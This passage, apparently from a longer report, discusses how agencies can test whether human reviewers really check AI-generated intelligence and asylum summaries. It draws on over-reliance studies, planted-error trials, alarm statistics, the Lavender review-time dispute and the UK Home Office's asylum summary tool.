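| Text copied whole | The AI's wording went into the product unchanged | Whether she checked it first |
| Reasons entered | Whether someone recorded a reason specific to this case | Whether she or a model wrote it |
| Queue length at approval | How much work was waiting when she approved | How she responded to the pressure |

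Review time is much better evidence against a careful review than for one. If a summary takes three minutes to read and a reviewer approves it 15 seconds after opening it, she did not read it then, though she may have read it earlier in an email or on paper. If she approves it after 20 minutes, she had time to read it but may have spent most of that time on something else.

A click on a report that the summary did not cite is the most useful log entry for telling whether a reviewer checked for omissions. A log that records only "sources opened: 6" would make the border analyst's review look thorough without showing whether any of the six were uncited.

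### Seventy-seven people and a misleading chatbot

The most detailed evidence on which log patterns go with over-reliance comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a chatbot gave 77 people false information. The participants, recruited from two universities, averaged 22 years old. They did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Quiz.** They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking and defended it.
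- **Article summary.** They summarized an article about sneezing with a chatbot that had 11 of its facts wrong.
- **Trip planning.** They collected details for a visit to Copenhagen. The researchers had prepared 20 false details for the chatbot to use, and participants could check them with a search engine.

For the last two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in a person's final answer. For the quiz, they compared each person's scores with and without the chatbot.

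A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deletions, copying, pasting and any pause longer than three seconds. The researchers cut these logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They found 154 groups, of which 54 met their tests for consistency. Eighteen of those went with unusually high or low over-reliance, and the researchers interpreted them as five patterns:

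| Pattern | Task | Heavy reliance | Light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip planning | Five or six times in a one-minute stretch, often whole paragraphs | One to three times, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task first | Article summary, trip planning | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task page near the start, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Switched pages three or four times in ten seconds, once for each item ranked | Read its answer, then ranked a series of items alone |
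| Editing | Article summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Made small changes at particular places |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused, then typed and deleted a question to the chatbot | Did not appear |

Questioning the tool does not prove that a reviewer is thinking independently. The nine people in the hesitation pattern seem to have suspected that something was wrong, and some asked good questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its answer, and they accepted it. One participant wrote that he or she had explained the disagreement to the chatbot and "it convinced me." In a workflow log, a pause and a follow-up question would look like careful review, so the agency would also have to check whether the reviewer then opened a source or only asked the tool again.

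The study is more useful for deciding what to log than for setting thresholds. Its copying rates come from trip planning, where people had to collect many details. A reviewer whose AI draft is already in the workflow system may never need to paste anything. Missing or damaged logs left 62 usable records for the quiz, 70 for the article and 60 for the trip. Each person produced many overlapping stretches of logged activity, so the patterns are based on far fewer people than the amount of data might imply. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. They also point out that a tight deadline or low motivation could produce the same behavior as misplaced trust.

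### Plenty of checking, few errors found

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people overseeing AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. The users described writing short prompts, skimming summaries, approving commands without reading them and, in one case, scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. No single behavior consistently distinguished good oversight from bad. A short prompt could be lazy or efficient, and a long exchange could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this."

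The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. In two tasks, the code had a defect that the automated checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. An intelligence analyst is in a similar position when every citation in a summary is genuine but the summary is wrong.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. Most of the others did not fail for want of activity:

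| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.)

In one task, the code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect, and testing a cancelled charge would not have. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. A log that counted tests would have counted each of these as one test. For the border summary, the equivalent of the refund test is to look for a report that would be surprising if the exercise were genuine.

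The participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first round. They did extra checking on about 92 percent of tasks with hidden defects in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. A manager who only counted checks would have missed this improvement. Practice, the feedback or both may explain it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is probably because people who find a defect then spend time fixing it. Participants also went without typing for more of the time on tasks they got right (62 percent) than on tasks they got wrong (43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not differ reliably between the two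 kinds of task.

The two studies had opposite results on pauses. Among the programmers, time without typing was associated with finding the defect, but in the quiz, a long pause before asking the chatbot a question was associated with accepting its error. The programmers could test the code themselves, while the quiz takers had no outside source to consult. An agency would need to test pauses on its own work before treating them as a good or bad sign.

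It may also be worth logging how recently a reviewer saw an error. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Twenty seconds per target

A widely repeated claim about review time concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to Abraham,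 the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work at one step. *Lavender Unveiled* (Agenjo, 2024) quotes him as saying that he spent 20 seconds "at this stage" and that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. But +972 Magazine, which had published the investigation, later attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in general.

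Israel's military, the IDF, rejected the description of Lavender. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF gave no review times and, as Elliott (2024) notes in *Expedient or Reckless?*, did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott suggests that the military was describing how the process was supposed to work, while the officers were describing how people actually used it.

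The Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) reported a longer range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours, for recommendations from Lavender and a second system, the Gospel. But the article, as reprinted by the NZ Herald, also supports much of the original criticism. Two people said the military had cut the human-derived intelligence required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

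Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin, say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". They attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. Dwoskin's three-minute minimum suggests that the whole process usually took longer than 20 seconds. One step within it could still have taken 20 seconds, and her account of people checking only the target's sex makes that quite plausible.

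Calculating how much time the staff had for reviews cannot settle the dispute either. Checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 1,850 hours at three minutes each. Dwoskin reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock. Even if only half of them did the vetting, three-minute checks would have taken each soldier a little over 12 hours, spread over several weeks. At five hours per check, each soldier would have needed more than 1,200 hours, so they could not have given everyone the longest review in that time.

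Elliott did a similar calculation for military lawyers. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimated that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time. That would allow about 17 minutes per target if the lawyers did nothing else, and he doubted they could sustain a diligent review. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in a comment that not every target needs a lawyer's review. If he is right, the calculation counts people whose review was not always required. An agency can make the same mistake if it counts the hours of reviewers whose approval a summary does not need.

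All the review times in this dispute come from interviews, not logs. Time stamps would show how long each step took and how much the times varied, but not whether the check was any good. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a target is male, but even an hour spent on that check would not reveal that the man had no connection to a militant group. The same applies to reviewing a summary. To interpret a review time, an agency needs to know which step it covers and which errors the reviewer could have found during that step.

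### Testing a signal against planted errors

Planted errors can show whether a log signal is related to detection, because testers know which reviews caught the error. Suppose a desk of eight analysts meets 384 planted errors in three months and catches 269, or 70 percent. In half of those reviews, the analyst opened at least one report that the summary did not cite. Analysts caught 163 of 192 errors (85 percent) in these reviews and 106 of 192 (55 percent) in the others. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 21 to 38 if the reviews are independent, so opening uncited reports is related to detection.

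The relationship might still be misleading, for example because the best analysts open more reports. Testers should therefore also compare each analyst's successes with her own failures. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked where participants looked and found that, overall, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the hidden defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the rate was higher in the task they got right. A manager who used the overall pattern to assess individuals would have wrongly treated a higher rate as a sign of failure.

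Participants' ratings of their own work were also more informative when the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. Those same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. Across people, however, higher ratings did not go with more checking. Confidence ratings were not informative, since participants rated their confidence four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed.

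Several other precautions would make the test fairer:

- Stop the clock at the reviewer's first correction, so that time spent fixing an error doesn't count as time spent finding it.
- Compare summaries of similar length with the same type of error, because a false date is quicker to find than an omission.
- Check correct summaries too, in case the signal reflects a willingness to object rather than skill.
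- Choose any threshold on one set of reviews and test it on a later set. Someone who tries 50 thresholds will probably find one that looks good by chance.

Even a signal that passes these tests will be wrong about most of the reviews it flags. Suppose the desk handles 6,400 summaries a month, 32 of them contain genuine material errors, and reviewers miss ten. Suppose also that a warning for fast approvals flags 1,280 reviews, or 20 percent, including six of the ten misses. A random sample of the same size would include about two, so rechecking the flagged reviews would be three times as productive. But in more than 99 percent of the flagged reviews, the reviewer did not miss a genuine error. The agency can use such a warning to decide which summaries to recheck first, but it would be unfair to use it as a finding against the reviewer.

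### Why signals decay

A signal that predicts detection today may stop doing so once staff know that managers are scoring it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. For example, opening an extra report suggests that an analyst has a question about it. If she gets credit for opening reports, she has a reason to open them even when she has no questions.

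Here is how the desk's figures might change after its managers announce that they will score the number of uncited reports opened:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the analyst opened an uncited report | 192 of 384 (50%) | 346 of 384 (90%) |
| Errors caught in those reviews | 163 of 192 (85%) | 246 of 346 (71%) |
| Errors caught in the other reviews | 106 of 192 (55%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
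| Errors caught overall | 269 of 384 (70%) | 269 of 384 (70%) |

The desk catches exactly as many errors as before, even though its reviews look much better in the log. The gap between the two kinds of review has shrunk from 30 points to about 10, which could be due to chance. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because busy people usually do what their managers count, and clicking on a report takes much less time than reading it.

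The easier a signal is to fake, the sooner it is likely to stop showing whether a review was substantive. An analyst can leave a window open while she does something else, change "large" to "sizable", or paste in a stock reason. Naming the report that is hardest to reconcile with the main judgment takes more knowledge, although she could ask a model to do it. Catching a planted error is harder to fake, because she has to find the error to get credit. An agency should therefore score reviewers on detection, use logs mainly to investigate the results, and check every few months whether the logs still match performance on planted errors. If managers announce a new target for a signal and the logs improve but detection does not, they should stop using that signal.

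### Monitoring the people who review

Keeping the signals secret might keep them useful for longer, but it would mean monitoring employees' work without telling them. Staff would probably find out, and they might then distrust the planted-error program as well. US intelligence agencies already monitor activity on classified networks to catch spies and leaks, but analysts who accept monitoring for that purpose may not accept a manager using their scrolling speed to judge their work.

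Using activity logs both to detect leaks and to measure review can create a conflict. If an analyst opens many reports outside her usual subject, leak-detection software may flag her as a risk, while the same behavior may raise her review score. If she thinks extra clicks will lead security to question her, she has a good reason to open only the cited reports. The agency should decide in advance how to tell thorough review from suspicious browsing, and explain the rule to analysts.

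Logs can be unfair to people who work in unusual ways, such as the specialist who skips the press items. Someone who prints the summary will seem to have approved it unread, and someone who uses a screen reader may produce a pattern the software has never recorded. The analyst should be able to see the log and explain what she was doing before a manager draws any conclusion from it.

Closer observation can also interfere with the work. Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud in a pilot test, but dropped the idea after participants fell silent when unsupervised and the task became more mentally demanding when they were supervised. Their participants had agreed to the logging, and the data were anonymous and only for research. Employees whose logs might affect their careers have much more reason to behave differently when they know they are being watched.

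An agency should collect only the signals that it has linked to reviewers catching defects. Tracking reviewers' eyes or heart rates has little justification at present. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded both, using smart glasses and a watch, and found no reliable sign of whether a person had caught the defect. For most purposes, the agency can pool the remaining signals by desk and delete the detailed records after a fixed period. If one analyst consistently approves summaries faster than anyone could read them, her manager should first check how many she receives per shift.

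## Running the checks before and after deployment

Running any of these tests once measures only one group of reviewers, using one version of a tool, at that month's pace of work. To know whether sign-off stays substantive, an agency has to test before launch, keep testing while people use the tool, and decide beforehand which results would be bad enough to act on.

### Before launch

The trial should reproduce a real working day. Testers can take the record of a busy shift and release summaries at the times they originally arrived, with the same deadlines and meetings. They should pick reviewers at random from the people who will do the job, since volunteers are probably keener than colleagues who will get the tool later.

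Nothing in the trial goes to an official, so testers can plant errors more often than they could in a live queue. If they alter one summary in 20, eight reviewers who each handle 40 summaries a day will receive 120 planted errors in seven and a half days. Because errors will be more common in the trial than in service, the measured detection rate will probably be somewhat too high.

The agency also needs a baseline without AI, which means finding out how often unaided analysts make material errors on similar questions with the same deadlines. Let *b* be the share of unaided products with a material error, *p* the share of AI summaries with one, and *D* the reviewers' detection rate. After review, a share *p*(1 − *D*) of the summaries still contain an error. The new process is therefore no worse than the old one only if

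*D* ≥ 1 − *b* / *p*

If unaided analysts make a material error in 12 percent of products and the tool makes one in 20 percent of summaries, reviewers need to catch at least 40 percent of the tool's errors to match the unaided error rate. If they catch only 30 percent, 14 percent of products will still contain an error, which is worse than without the tool. The required catch rate is somewhat higher than 40 percent because reviewers also introduce errors.

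A very good tool makes this condition too easy to meet. A tool that errs in 5 percent of summaries does better than the unaided analysts even if nobody reviews its summaries. The agency then has to base the pass mark on how much harm the remaining errors could do.

The agency has to write down the pass marks before the trial and give them to someone outside the project. One workable rule is to launch only if reviewers catch at least 90 of the 120 planted errors. Without a mark fixed in advance, a team that has spent a year on a tool will be tempted to accept 84. Under this rule, a group that truly detects 80 percent of errors would pass about 93 percent of the time, and a group that detects 70 percent would pass about 14 percent of the time. The agency should also set a minimum detection rate for omissions and a maximum false-alarm rate, so that reviewers can't pass by checking only citations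 or by rejecting everything.

### Sampling in service

Planted errors should continue after launch, along with full rechecks of summaries that reviewers have already signed. A simple random sample of signed summaries would mostly contain routine ones from quiet hours. The agency should instead divide them by stakes and workload, counting an hour as busy when more summaries arrive than the desk has time to review, and sample each group separately. This is how one quarter might look:

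| Group | Summaries signed | Rechecked | Errors found | Errors implied in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, busy | 200 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| High stakes, quiet | 400 | 50 | 2 | 16 |
| Routine, busy | 1,400 | 50 | 3 | 84 |
| Routine, quiet | 4,000 | 50 | 1 | 80 |
| All | 6,000 | 200 | 11 | 200 |

The recheckers found errors in 5.5 percent of their sample, but they deliberately oversampled the risky summaries. Weighting each group by its true size gives about 200 errors in 6,000 summaries, or 3.3 percent. The smallest group should worry a manager most, because one in ten of these important summaries went out wrong. That figure is rough because the recheckers sampled only 50 summaries from the group, though a simple random sample of 200 would have included only about seven. At two hours each, the rechecks would take 400 hours a quarter, or about 31 hours a week.

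The agency needs more checks during a crisis, which is also when managers most want to cancel them. It should define a crisis in advance, for example as any day when the queue is twice its usual length, so that nobody has to argue for the extra work. Testers shouldn't plant errors in a queue of urgent warnings, but they can recheck five signed summaries every night, or 70 over two weeks. If 2 percent normally go out with an error, the recheckers should find one or two errors in those 70, and the probability of finding five or more by chance is only about 1 percent. The agency should report these results separately in the quarterly figures, because combining them with results from quieter weeks would hide a rise in errors during the crisis.

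An agency should retest whenever the model or interface changes, even if the change is an improvement. A new model makes different mistakes, and reviewers who had learned to spot invented dates may not notice two events merged into one. An interface that moves the list of uncited reports behind a tab could lower the detection rate for omissions even if the summaries stay the same. The agency can retest by giving the new version to a random half of the desk for a month. If each half meets 60 planted errors, the comparison would have about a two-in-three chance of revealing a drop in detection from 80 to 60 percent. An agency that can't retest as often as its supplier releases new models should skip some releases.

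### An alarm rule

Suppose a desk handles 2,000 summaries a quarter and testers plant an error in one of every 50, which makes 40. The agency sets an alarm for any quarter in which reviewers catch 26 or fewer. If the errors are about equally hard to find and reviewers catch each one independently with probability *D*, the chance of an alarm is the sum, for every *k* from 0 to 26, of

C(40, *k*) × *D*ᵏ × (1 − *D*)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

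where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* errors they catch.

| True detection rate | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance of at least one alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 79% | over 99% |
| 50% | 98% | over 99% |

The rule works very well for telling a good desk from one that misses half of its errors, but it is much slower to detect a desk that has slipped from catching 80 percent of errors to catching 70 percent. To detect that smaller decline, the agency can add up the last four quarters and set a second alarm for when a desk catches 117 or fewer of 160 errors. A desk that catches 80 percent would trip this yearly alarm about 2 percent of the time, and one that catches 70 percent would trip it about 83 percent of the time.

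With many desks, false alarms become routine. If ten desks all truly detect 80 percent, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will trip the quarterly alarm during a year. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, and nobody should lose a bonus over it.

The total can also hide a failure on one type of error. If 16 of the 40 planted errors are omissions, a desk could catch all the other 24 and only three omissions, score 27 and pass. Omissions therefore need their own alarm threshold. An alarm that goes off when nine or fewer of the 16 are caught would do so about 3 percent of the time for reviewers who catch 80 percent of omissions on average, and 77 percent of the time for reviewers who catch half.

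An agency could escalate a case when any of these things happens:

- Reviewers catch 26 or fewer of the 40 planted errors, or nine or fewer of the 16 omissions.
- Reviewers wrongly change nine or more of 80 summaries that testers know to be correct. (A desk with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would do this about 2 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent rate about 99 percent of the time.)
- An official receives a product with a grave error that came from a summary.
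- Nobody carries out a scheduled check.

Testers should first check whether the planted errors were fair and whether the reviewers could open the sources. If both are true, they should tell someone senior to the desk's manager, and a separate team should recheck the desk's recent high-stakes products during the inquiry.

### Forty-five failures in 203 asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has tested a summary tool in a setting that resembles intelligence analysis. Its caseworkers decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 they have had an AI tool that summarizes each transcript.

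The 2024 pilot had some of the features a trial needs. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 in a comparison group without it. Those with the tool spent 23 fewer minutes going through transcripts, a 32 percent reduction, and a spot check found decisions of similar quality in both groups. The Home Office chose the units by availability and relied on caseworkers' own records, and it acknowledged both limits.

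But the pilot could not show whether caseworkers catch errors. Technical specialists read every summary beforehand and withdrew the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so caseworkers never saw the summaries that would have tested them. The finding about decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened. When the Home Office interviewed caseworkers to look into over-reliance, none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of such influence, as shown by the shoppers who underestimated how much Amazon's AI summaries swayed them. The designers had also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so tracing a suspicious sentence took longer.

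*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests. After the rollout, specialists checked a sample of 203 summaries. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the specialists chose them at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 percent.

Open Rights Group, which investigated the tool over six months, objects that the sample of 203 summaries was tiny. Its report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the sample at 0.3 percent of the summaries generated from April to July. That figure rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, and the true number of summaries may be smaller because the tool only went into operation on April 27.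 The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many summaries the specialists check and hardly at all on their share of the total. How the specialists picked the 203 matters more, and so does the sample's inability to show whether the tool fails more often for some nationalities or kinds of claim, since it contains so few cases.

The grading is open to doubt. Summaries that fail or attract a flag get a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed this way failed again. If all 45 initial failures were among the 56, the second reviewers must have reversed at least 15 of them, which means trained specialists disagreed about at least a third of the initial failures. Counting only the summaries that failed twice lowers the failure rate to 15 percent.

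The pilot's 9 percent and the later results use different standards. Open Rights Group compares them and concludes that the tool does worse in service, which may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. In the pilot, missing information was enough to disqualify a summary. On the form specialists now use, Illingworth reports, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form covers omissions of the most important facts separately, under relevance, and a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist could still call a summary with a large gap useless, but one that reads well and omits a single decisive fact, such as the quartermaster, could pass.

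Even a perfect form would measure only the quality of the summaries, not how often caseworkers catch the errors in them. If 22 percent of summaries are faulty, about 2 percent of cases go forward with an uncorrected error when caseworkers catch nine in ten, and about 18 percent do when they catch two in ten. The audit's 45 failures in 203 are consistent with either rate.

Ministers have answered this concern by pointing to caseworkers' duties. Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, wrote in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* that caseworkers have to read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Those checks concern conduct, and a caseworker can consider a document without noticing that the summary misstates it. Illingworth sees a contradiction between the duty to read everything and the 23 minutes that ministers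 count as a benefit, because those are minutes of reading the transcript. The two could be consistent if the summary helps a caseworker recall an interview she already knows. Nobody has published the activity logs that might settle the question.

Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The low count doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, because caseworkers may miss errors or correct them in their own notes without reporting them.

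The Home Office could estimate the detection rate with fairly little effort. For each failed summary that a caseworker had already used, someone could look for the error in the decision letter and case notes. Thirty or 45 cases would give only a rough estimate, but no estimate exists yet. Testers could also alter summaries of closed cases and give them to caseworkers in a training session with a normal workload.

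The Home Office will soon have a reason to retest its asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies the underlying model as GPT-4, which OpenAI told WIRED it would retire in January. Open Rights Group names the related GPT-4o, so it isn't certain which version the change affects. The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

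Asylum seekers are the people most likely to notice what is missing from these summaries, but they do not see them. The equivalent group in an intelligence agency is the collectors, whom the agency can ask. The officer who runs the quartermaster, for example, would see at once that the border summary had left the quartermaster out. The agency could send a random sample of summaries to the collectors whose reports the search returned. This would take each of them a few minutes and might expose omissions that a second analyst would miss.

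### Who should run the checks

A desk's manager knows the work best but has a deadline to meet, and often a target, and that pressure can weaken routine checks. The UK's borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), reported an example in *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers asylum decisions generally and predates the full rollout of the summary tool. Of 252 caseworkers who answered his inspectorate's survey, 84 percent thought senior managers put quantity first and 2 percent thought they put quality first. Senior caseworkers were supposed to check every two months on the specialists who grade decisions, but some units had stopped doing so. The ministry had also cut its target for routine sampling of decisions from 3.5 to 2 percent, while adding a 2 percent sample of interviews.

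An outsider with the raw data can also catch problems in the scoring. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54 percent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's own figure was 62 percent, and neither side could explain the gap. Officials had also proposed to describe two of the unsatisfactory grades as "correct decisions with errors". Those grades covered another 40 percent of decisions, so the Home Office could have reported 94 percent as correct even if the decisions had not improved.

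Classification limits who can do this in an intelligence agency. Access depends on a clearance and on a need to know about a particular source, so a tester with the highest clearance may still be unable to open the quartermaster's report. Four groups could take part:

| Who | What they can see | Main weakness | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Most of what the desk sees | Answers for the desk's output | Explain results and check workload |
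| Tradecraft staff | The sources, once the agency grants access | Report to the same leadership | Run the trial, plant errors and keep the scores |
| Inspector general | Nearly everything, on request | Audits only now and then | Rescore a sample and confirm that the tests took place |
| Outside overseer | Whatever its law allows | Knows little of the daily work | Compare agencies and publish what it can |

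Tradecraft staff should run most of the checks, because planting a believable omission requires both knowledge of the subject and independence from the desk being tested. They should send their results to the inspector general and the agency's leaders at the same time, so that nobody can quietly revise a bad quarter's results. People without clearance can also help, since they can choose at random which record numbers the testers recheck, and hold a sealed copy of the pass marks, without reading any intelligence.

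Inspectors general already have access to records and a reason to look at AI. The NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2025 states that the NSA did not refuse, delay or restrict the inspector general's access to records. It also lists an audit, required by a 2023 defense law, of how the agency was integrating AI.

Other audits under that law focus on whether agencies have the right policies. The DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the Energy Department had met one of the two requirements it was mainly responsible for, and could not meet most of the other 11 until the Director of National Intelligence acted. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that the intelligence arms of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were in the early stages of adopting AI. The FBI had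 an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of its AI uses, but an agency could have all of these and still not know whether its analysts notice a wrong summary.

Outside bodies have also started to review how intelligence agencies use AI. *Review report of the agencies use of AI*, from New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence (IGIS), examined how the country's two intelligence agencies assess, approve and deploy AI, and how they check their own compliance. The inspector-general published a summary that left out technical capabilities and operations, and kept the detail in a classified version. The public part of such a report might include a detection rate for each agency, since a percentage reveals much less than a description of the tool. In Canada, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) by NSIRA, the independent body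 that reviews the country's national security work, was still in progress in December 2025.

Any of these bodies needs enough people. The US Defense Department, which contains the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, has an office that oversees its responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Three people could write guidance for that many uses, but they could not plant errors in the queue for each one. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define who is responsible for what.

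### Which of Pfaff's proposals would measure judgment

In her June 2026 article, the intelligence researcher Debora Pfaff argues that a generative model becomes a co-author of the analyst's reasoning, because it shapes how she frames a problem before she reaches a conclusion. Reviewers then have to judge the credibility of work that is partly the model's. She makes five recommendations:

1. Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
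2. Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and other structured ways of challenging a judgment.
3. Analysts should use several AI models alongside human judgment, so that one tool does not push everyone toward the same answer.
4. Agencies should train analysts in the limits of AI, including its inventions, biases and overconfidence.
5. Agencies should keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold after-action reviews when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes.

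Marking AI contributions would help testers choose which products to sample and identify which version of the tool produced them. It would not measure judgment, because checked and unchecked text would get the same mark. Prompts are a little more informative. For example, "Summarize the evidence that this is an exercise" invites a one-sided answer, and a reviewer who saw that prompt would know to look for evidence against that conclusion.

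Audit logs record what analysts did, so they have the same weaknesses as other activity data. After-action reviews go deeper, but they start from mistakes that someone discovered. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because they leave out errors that no one noticed and errors that an analyst quietly fixed.

Managers usually call for devil's advocacy on contentious questions. If they instead assigned it for a random sample of signed products and gave the advocates access to all the sources, the errors the advocates found would give an estimate of what the original reviewers had missed.

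Validation steps come closest to directly measuring whether sign-off is substantive, but Pfaff does not specify what they should contain. A checklist would give reviewers another box to tick, while planting known errors would let an agency measure how often reviewers catch them. Training and using several models might improve judgment, but the agency would need that detection rate to find out whether they had.

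### What to tell the officials

An official who relies on an assessment needs to know how far a person checked it. CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* covers how to present such intelligence to senior decision-makers. The research was commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports intelligence assessment at the center of the UK government, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In the United States, agencies are already expected under Directive 505 to tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced what they receive.

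A detection rate on its own would confuse most readers. An official who sees "80 percent" on a product may think it has an 80 percent chance of being right. The share of products that still contain an error is easier to use. If the tool makes a material error in 5 percent of summaries and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, about one product in 100 goes out with an error from the summary. If reviewers catch half, it is one in 40. Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, so the agency should present this share as a minimum. It should also explain that the share measures only whether products reflect their sources, not whether their forecasts are right.

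A quarterly note to regular readers should include these rates, any alarm, and what the inquiry found. Results by type of error should stay classified, because a foreign service that learned a desk catches few omissions would have good reason to bury a true report under dozens of press releases.

Each product can carry a shorter statement about its own review. For the border assessment, one analyst could truthfully write, "AI-assisted summary; analyst read all 30 reports." Her colleague would have to write, "AI-assisted summary; analyst did not read the underlying reports." The official could then decide whether to wait until after five o'clock.

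## What to change when reviewers fail the checks

A desk that fails a check needs a remedy that fits the cause. More training will not help an analyst who has 12 minutes for two hours of reading, and an analyst who cannot open the quartermaster's report needs access to it rather than a longer deadline. Some popular remedies make reviewers more or less willing to object without making them better at telling wrong summaries from right ones.

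### Finding the cause

Low detection can come from too little time, sources that reviewers can't reach, too little skill, or no authority to object.

| Possible cause | How to test for it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Double the time for a random half of reviews | Fewer summaries per reviewer, or more reviewers |
| Sources out of reach | Put the decisive report on the screen | Wider access, or a display of uncited reports |
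| Too little skill | Provide both the time and the report, and see whether reviewers still miss the error | Training, or a reviewer who knows the subject |
| No authority to object | Ask reviewers in private which doubts they kept to themselves | A right to hold the product, and an easier way to object |

Testers should change one condition at a time. Each test should use new planted errors of the same type, because reviewers already know about the old ones. Suppose a desk catches 20 of 40 omissions under normal conditions, 22 of 40 with twice the time, and 34 of 40 when the system displays the uncited reports beside the summary. The gain from extra time could easily be chance, but the gain from the display is too large for that. The agency should therefore change the display before it hires more reviewers.

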